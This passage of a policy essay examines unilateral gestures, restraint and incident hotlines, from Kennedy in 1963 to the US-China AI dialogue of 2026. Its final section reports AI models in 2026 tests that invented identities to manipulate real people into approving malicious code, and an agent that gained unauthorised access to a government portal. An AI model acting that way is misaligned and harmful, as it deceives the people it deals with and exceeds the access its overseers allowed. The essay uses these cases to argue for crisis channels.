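On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy gave a speech asking Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. He also announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. Khrushchev welcomed it and said that the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers. The two governments agreed to set up a hotline ten days after the speech and signed the Limited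 Test Ban Treaty in August. That autumn Kennedy approved a large sale of wheat to the Soviet Union, and both countries supported a United Nations resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit.

In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a test of ideas like Osgood's. He argued that unilateral gestures had lowered tension enough for the two sides to negotiate, and that the process slowed when Washington stopped making new gestures in late October, before Kennedy's assassination.

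The gestures involved little sacrifice, as Etzioni himself recognised. The United States had finished a large series of tests in 1962 and needed time to study the results. A government that meant to cheat later could have made the same offer, so by Kydd's standard the offer revealed little about American intentions.

The thaw also had other possible causes. The missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him reason to want better relations with Washington. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), gives most weight to an understanding over Germany that included denying West Germany its own nuclear weapons. If he is right, the speech helped the two sides settle a dispute on terms that both were already coming to accept.

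One episode cannot separate these causes. In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman studied decades of dealings among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. They found that governments tended to answer cooperation with cooperation, though their policies were slow to change. This fits Osgood's advice to keep cooperating for a while without a response. It is weaker support for applying his plan to AI, because the technology could change before a rival's slow bureaucracy responds.

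### The withdrawals of 1991

The exchange between Bush and Gorbachev in 1991 was much larger. In August, a failed coup in Moscow raised fears that the Soviet Union would break up and lose control of its nuclear weapons. Bush's advisers prepared a set of unilateral measures in about three weeks, and he announced them on 27 September. The United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines, and end the round-the-clock alert of its bombers. He asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps.

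Gorbachev replied eight days later. He matched most of the American measures, took more than 500 long-range missiles off alert and announced a one-year halt to nuclear testing. Boris Yeltsin added to the cuts in January 1992, and by that May Russia had moved the tactical warheads in the other former Soviet republics back to its own territory. By comparison, START had taken about nine years to negotiate.

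The lack of inspections helped make this speed possible. But three decades later, American officials could only estimate that Russia had between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads, and they accused it of not fulfilling all its pledges.

Most of the American weapons had also lost their purpose. The short-range nuclear shells in West Germany had been meant for a Soviet invasion that nobody expected any more. Giving them up was therefore a weak signal in Kydd's sense. The exchange is better evidence of how quickly two governments can act once they share a fear, since Bush and Gorbachev both worried more about stray warheads than about each other. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a fear of losing control of the technology, but the American and Chinese governments would have to feel it at the same time.

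### Promising not to dominate

A state that might soon be far stronger than its rival has a harder promise to make. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a United States that acquires powerful AI well before anyone else. It defines "trampling" as using such a lead to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" as deciding not to trample even when it would be easy. The aim of demonstrating restraint is to make other states less likely to launch a preventive attack on the United States.

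Patell and Guest identify two problems with costly signals here. The first, which they call power shift, is that a sacrifice that looks large today may be trivial beside what a dominant state could gain later. In the table above, a hostile state gains 3 from being trusted, so it would refuse to make a gesture that loses it 4, and the refusal would expose it. If powerful AI raised the state's payoff for racing alone from 5 to 50, it would gain 48 from being trusted and would accept the loss of 4 to hide its intentions.

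The other problem, type shift, is that a state's aims may change, as Jervis warned. Here a rival would also have to guess how people would behave with more power than anyone has ever held.

A public pledge has both problems. It works by exposing a government to punishment if it breaks its word, but American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to China to benefit the United States. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant state might no longer need those dealings.

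So Patell and Guest also look for what they call foreclosure guarantees: actions after which trampling would be very difficult or impossible, whatever the state later wanted. They discuss measures that the United States could begin now, including:

- writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave;
- using hardware to keep AI systems from having certain capabilities;
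- changing who may use the most powerful systems inside government, by what procedures, and under what war powers.

Some of these steps would be hard for Beijing to check. A government could publish one specification and secretly train a model on another, so China would need some of the monitoring methods that other parts of the field have yet to develop. Better protection for China's nuclear forces would avoid this problem, because Chinese leaders could inspect the protections themselves.

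Patell and Guest accept that restraint is hard to demonstrate if everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. They are more hopeful about the more likely case, in which China doubts that such power is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to trample China. Reassurance then only has to reduce China's fear enough to make attacking look worse than waiting. The earlier sabotage example, in which the weaker state would accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 10 per cent, assumed that a dominant rival would certainly subjugate it. If the weaker state thought the chance of subjugation was only one half, it would accept a risk of up to 5 per cent.

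Patell and Guest argue that the United States would benefit from making concessions to its adversaries, despite the common complaint that it should make none, because a preventive war would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. They add that it sometimes made similar choices about its nuclear forces during the Cold War.

This does not fully answer the fear that reassurance invites coercion. As Jervis described in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), a concession calms a frightened rival but encourages an ambitious one, and governments often cannot tell which they face. If China became sure that American AI would never threaten the Chinese state, it might take greater risks over Taiwan. Restraint as Patell and Guest define it would leave the United States free to use AI in Taiwan's defence. But Chinese leaders might regard the loss of Taiwan as a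 threat to their own rule, and then a promise that preserved this freedom would not reassure them much. A foreclosure guarantee carries a greater risk of coercion than a pledge, because a government cannot withdraw the guarantee if its rival turns out to be ambitious.

### Hotlines and rules for encounters

Rivals that trust each other too little to limit their weapons can still agree to prevent accidents from causing a war. During the Cuban missile crisis, letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev took many hours to arrive. The hotline that followed used teleprinters so that each side could read and translate messages carefully. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship.

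The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with the behaviour that caused emergencies between the American and Soviet navies. Their warships had been following each other closely and sometimes colliding, while aircraft flew low over the other side's ships. The agreement barred mock attacks on the other side's ships and required captains to signal their manoeuvres. The Soviet Union had wanted a minimum distance between ships, but the agreement did not set one. Naval officers met regularly in private to review violations. Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), and the two navies kept using it through some of the worst years of the Cold War.

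| | Hotline, 1963 | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | US-China AI channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Any emergency | Encounters between ships and aircraft at sea | "Incidents", with no public definition |
| Rules of conduct | None | Detailed | None published |
| Operated by | Military and government staff in each capital | The two navies | Not announced |
| Regular review | Occasional technical upgrades | Usually once a year | Possibly through the AI dialogue |

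Washington and Beijing have a mixed record with such arrangements. China suspended several military talks, including those on safety at sea, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel that one side suspends to show anger is likely to be unavailable in a crisis. Some Chinese officers also reportedly worry that safer encounters would only encourage American forces to come closer.

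### The dialogue agreed in September 2026

The US and Chinese governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, which ended without an agreement. They tried again in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as calling this the first AI dialogue held under those negotiations. Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for incidents.

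*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' statements together. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the State Council said "in November 2026". *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also uses "AI" throughout.

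President Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he dislikes the word "artificial", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term. In American statements, the term therefore covers AI in general. The dialogue's name does not mean the two governments have agreed to discuss limits on machines that far exceed human abilities. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

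Neither announcement defined an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, reported that, as of 17 November, public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

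CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also promised to speed up work on military communication. According to Xinhua's Chinese list of the summit's outcomes, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. Military communication may matter as much as the AI channel, since an AI incident that looked like an attack would quickly involve the armed forces.

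### What happened in November

According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He also said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November, but it is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue that month. Xinhua's Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions neither a session nor the incident channel, and neither do Bessent's remarks the next day in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had suggested in September that the "next exchange" probably meant the leaders' meeting. If so, the exchange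 took place, but neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks mention the sharing of test methods that he had predicted.

The main reported result was a principle that Bessent said the two leaders had agreed on: humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This would go further than earlier statements about nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions, and reports Xi speaking only of keeping AI under human control. Outsiders could not easily check whether the principle was being followed, and a hostile government could endorse it without giving anything up, so it reveals little about either side's intentions.

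The leaders also differed over regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned it could hamper innovation. The American rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips took effect on the day the leaders met. Bessent argued that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Beijing had to weigh any reassurance it took from the talks against the chip rule and these statements.

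### How Chinese officials describe the relationship

Chinese statements place AI within what Beijing calls a "constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability". This covers the whole relationship, so it is much wider than the military meaning of strategic stability described earlier. In Xinhua's Chinese account of the September talks, Xi describes a relationship based mainly on cooperation, with competition kept within limits, manageable differences and the prospect of peace. By November the official formula also required respect, fairness and reciprocity, and Xi again told Trump to handle Taiwan correctly.

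Xi said in September that China and the United States compete on AI but have even more room to cooperate, and that each should develop its own strengths instead of guarding against the other. He wanted them to prevent misuse together and keep the technology under human control. In Shenzhen he repeated that AI must always remain under human control, and called for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks. Xinhua used the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence in his remarks, but reported that Trump proposed cooperation on "super intelligence", along with farm products and energy.

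Xi also spoke in September of building peace by accumulating mutual trust, which is close to Osgood's idea of gradual steps. He proposed no specific first step on AI, such as opening a data centre or publishing a developer's test results. His objection to countries guarding against each other seems aimed at American technology controls. If so, Beijing may expect the United States to move first by relaxing them.

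The talks with Russia in Shenzhen produced similar language. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that positive interaction among major countries is "not optional, but a must". The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said their declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

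Governments can speak warmly of cooperation while remaining deeply suspicious of each other. Earlier in the autumn, both governments had treated calls to slow AI as a trick. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that Trump called fears of extinction a conspiracy to help China, while Chinese officials and state-backed media accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of spreading fear to help the United States. A government that sees a warning as a trick may see a unilateral pause the same way. This is another reason for a state to begin by plainly giving up something it would need for dominance.

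### When an AI model causes the incident

Several times in 2026, AI models entered real outside systems or deceived real people during tests. In a security test by Britain's AISI, one Anthropic model invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. AISI said no harm resulted. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* also reports that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June.

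Neither case caused a crisis between governments. Australia and Britain are American allies and had little reason to suspect an attack. But if an American model had broken into a Chinese power company in the same way, Beijing would have had to decide whether the break-in was an accident or the start of the sabotage that MAIM's proponents describe. The 2026 cases therefore support having a channel, although they do not show that one would work.

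Like a promise that anyone could make, a message saying that an intrusion was an accident is weak evidence, since a saboteur would send it too. At Anzio, the German commander believed his opponent's explanation for the gas cloud, but he could also see that a German shell had hit the gas store. A warning is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything. Suppose that half of all intrusions are accidents, and that a government gives early warning of half its accidents but only one in twenty of its deliberate attacks. A victim that receives an early warning can be about 91 per cent confident that the intrusion was an accident. A victim that discovers the intrusion first can be only about 34 per cent confident, and a later denial does not raise that figure.

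Early warnings require companies to notice what their models have done and tell their government within hours. The British test took place in July, but the public did not learn of it until August. A government may also hesitate to admit that its most advanced models can escape their tests, or to hand over records that would prove an incident was an accident, because either would show a rival what the models can do.

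*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. The Incidents at Sea Agreement suggests that regular meetings could settle which events each side must report, how quickly, and with what evidence. Officials could begin with the tests that went wrong in 2026, since many of the details are already public and discussing them would reveal few secrets.
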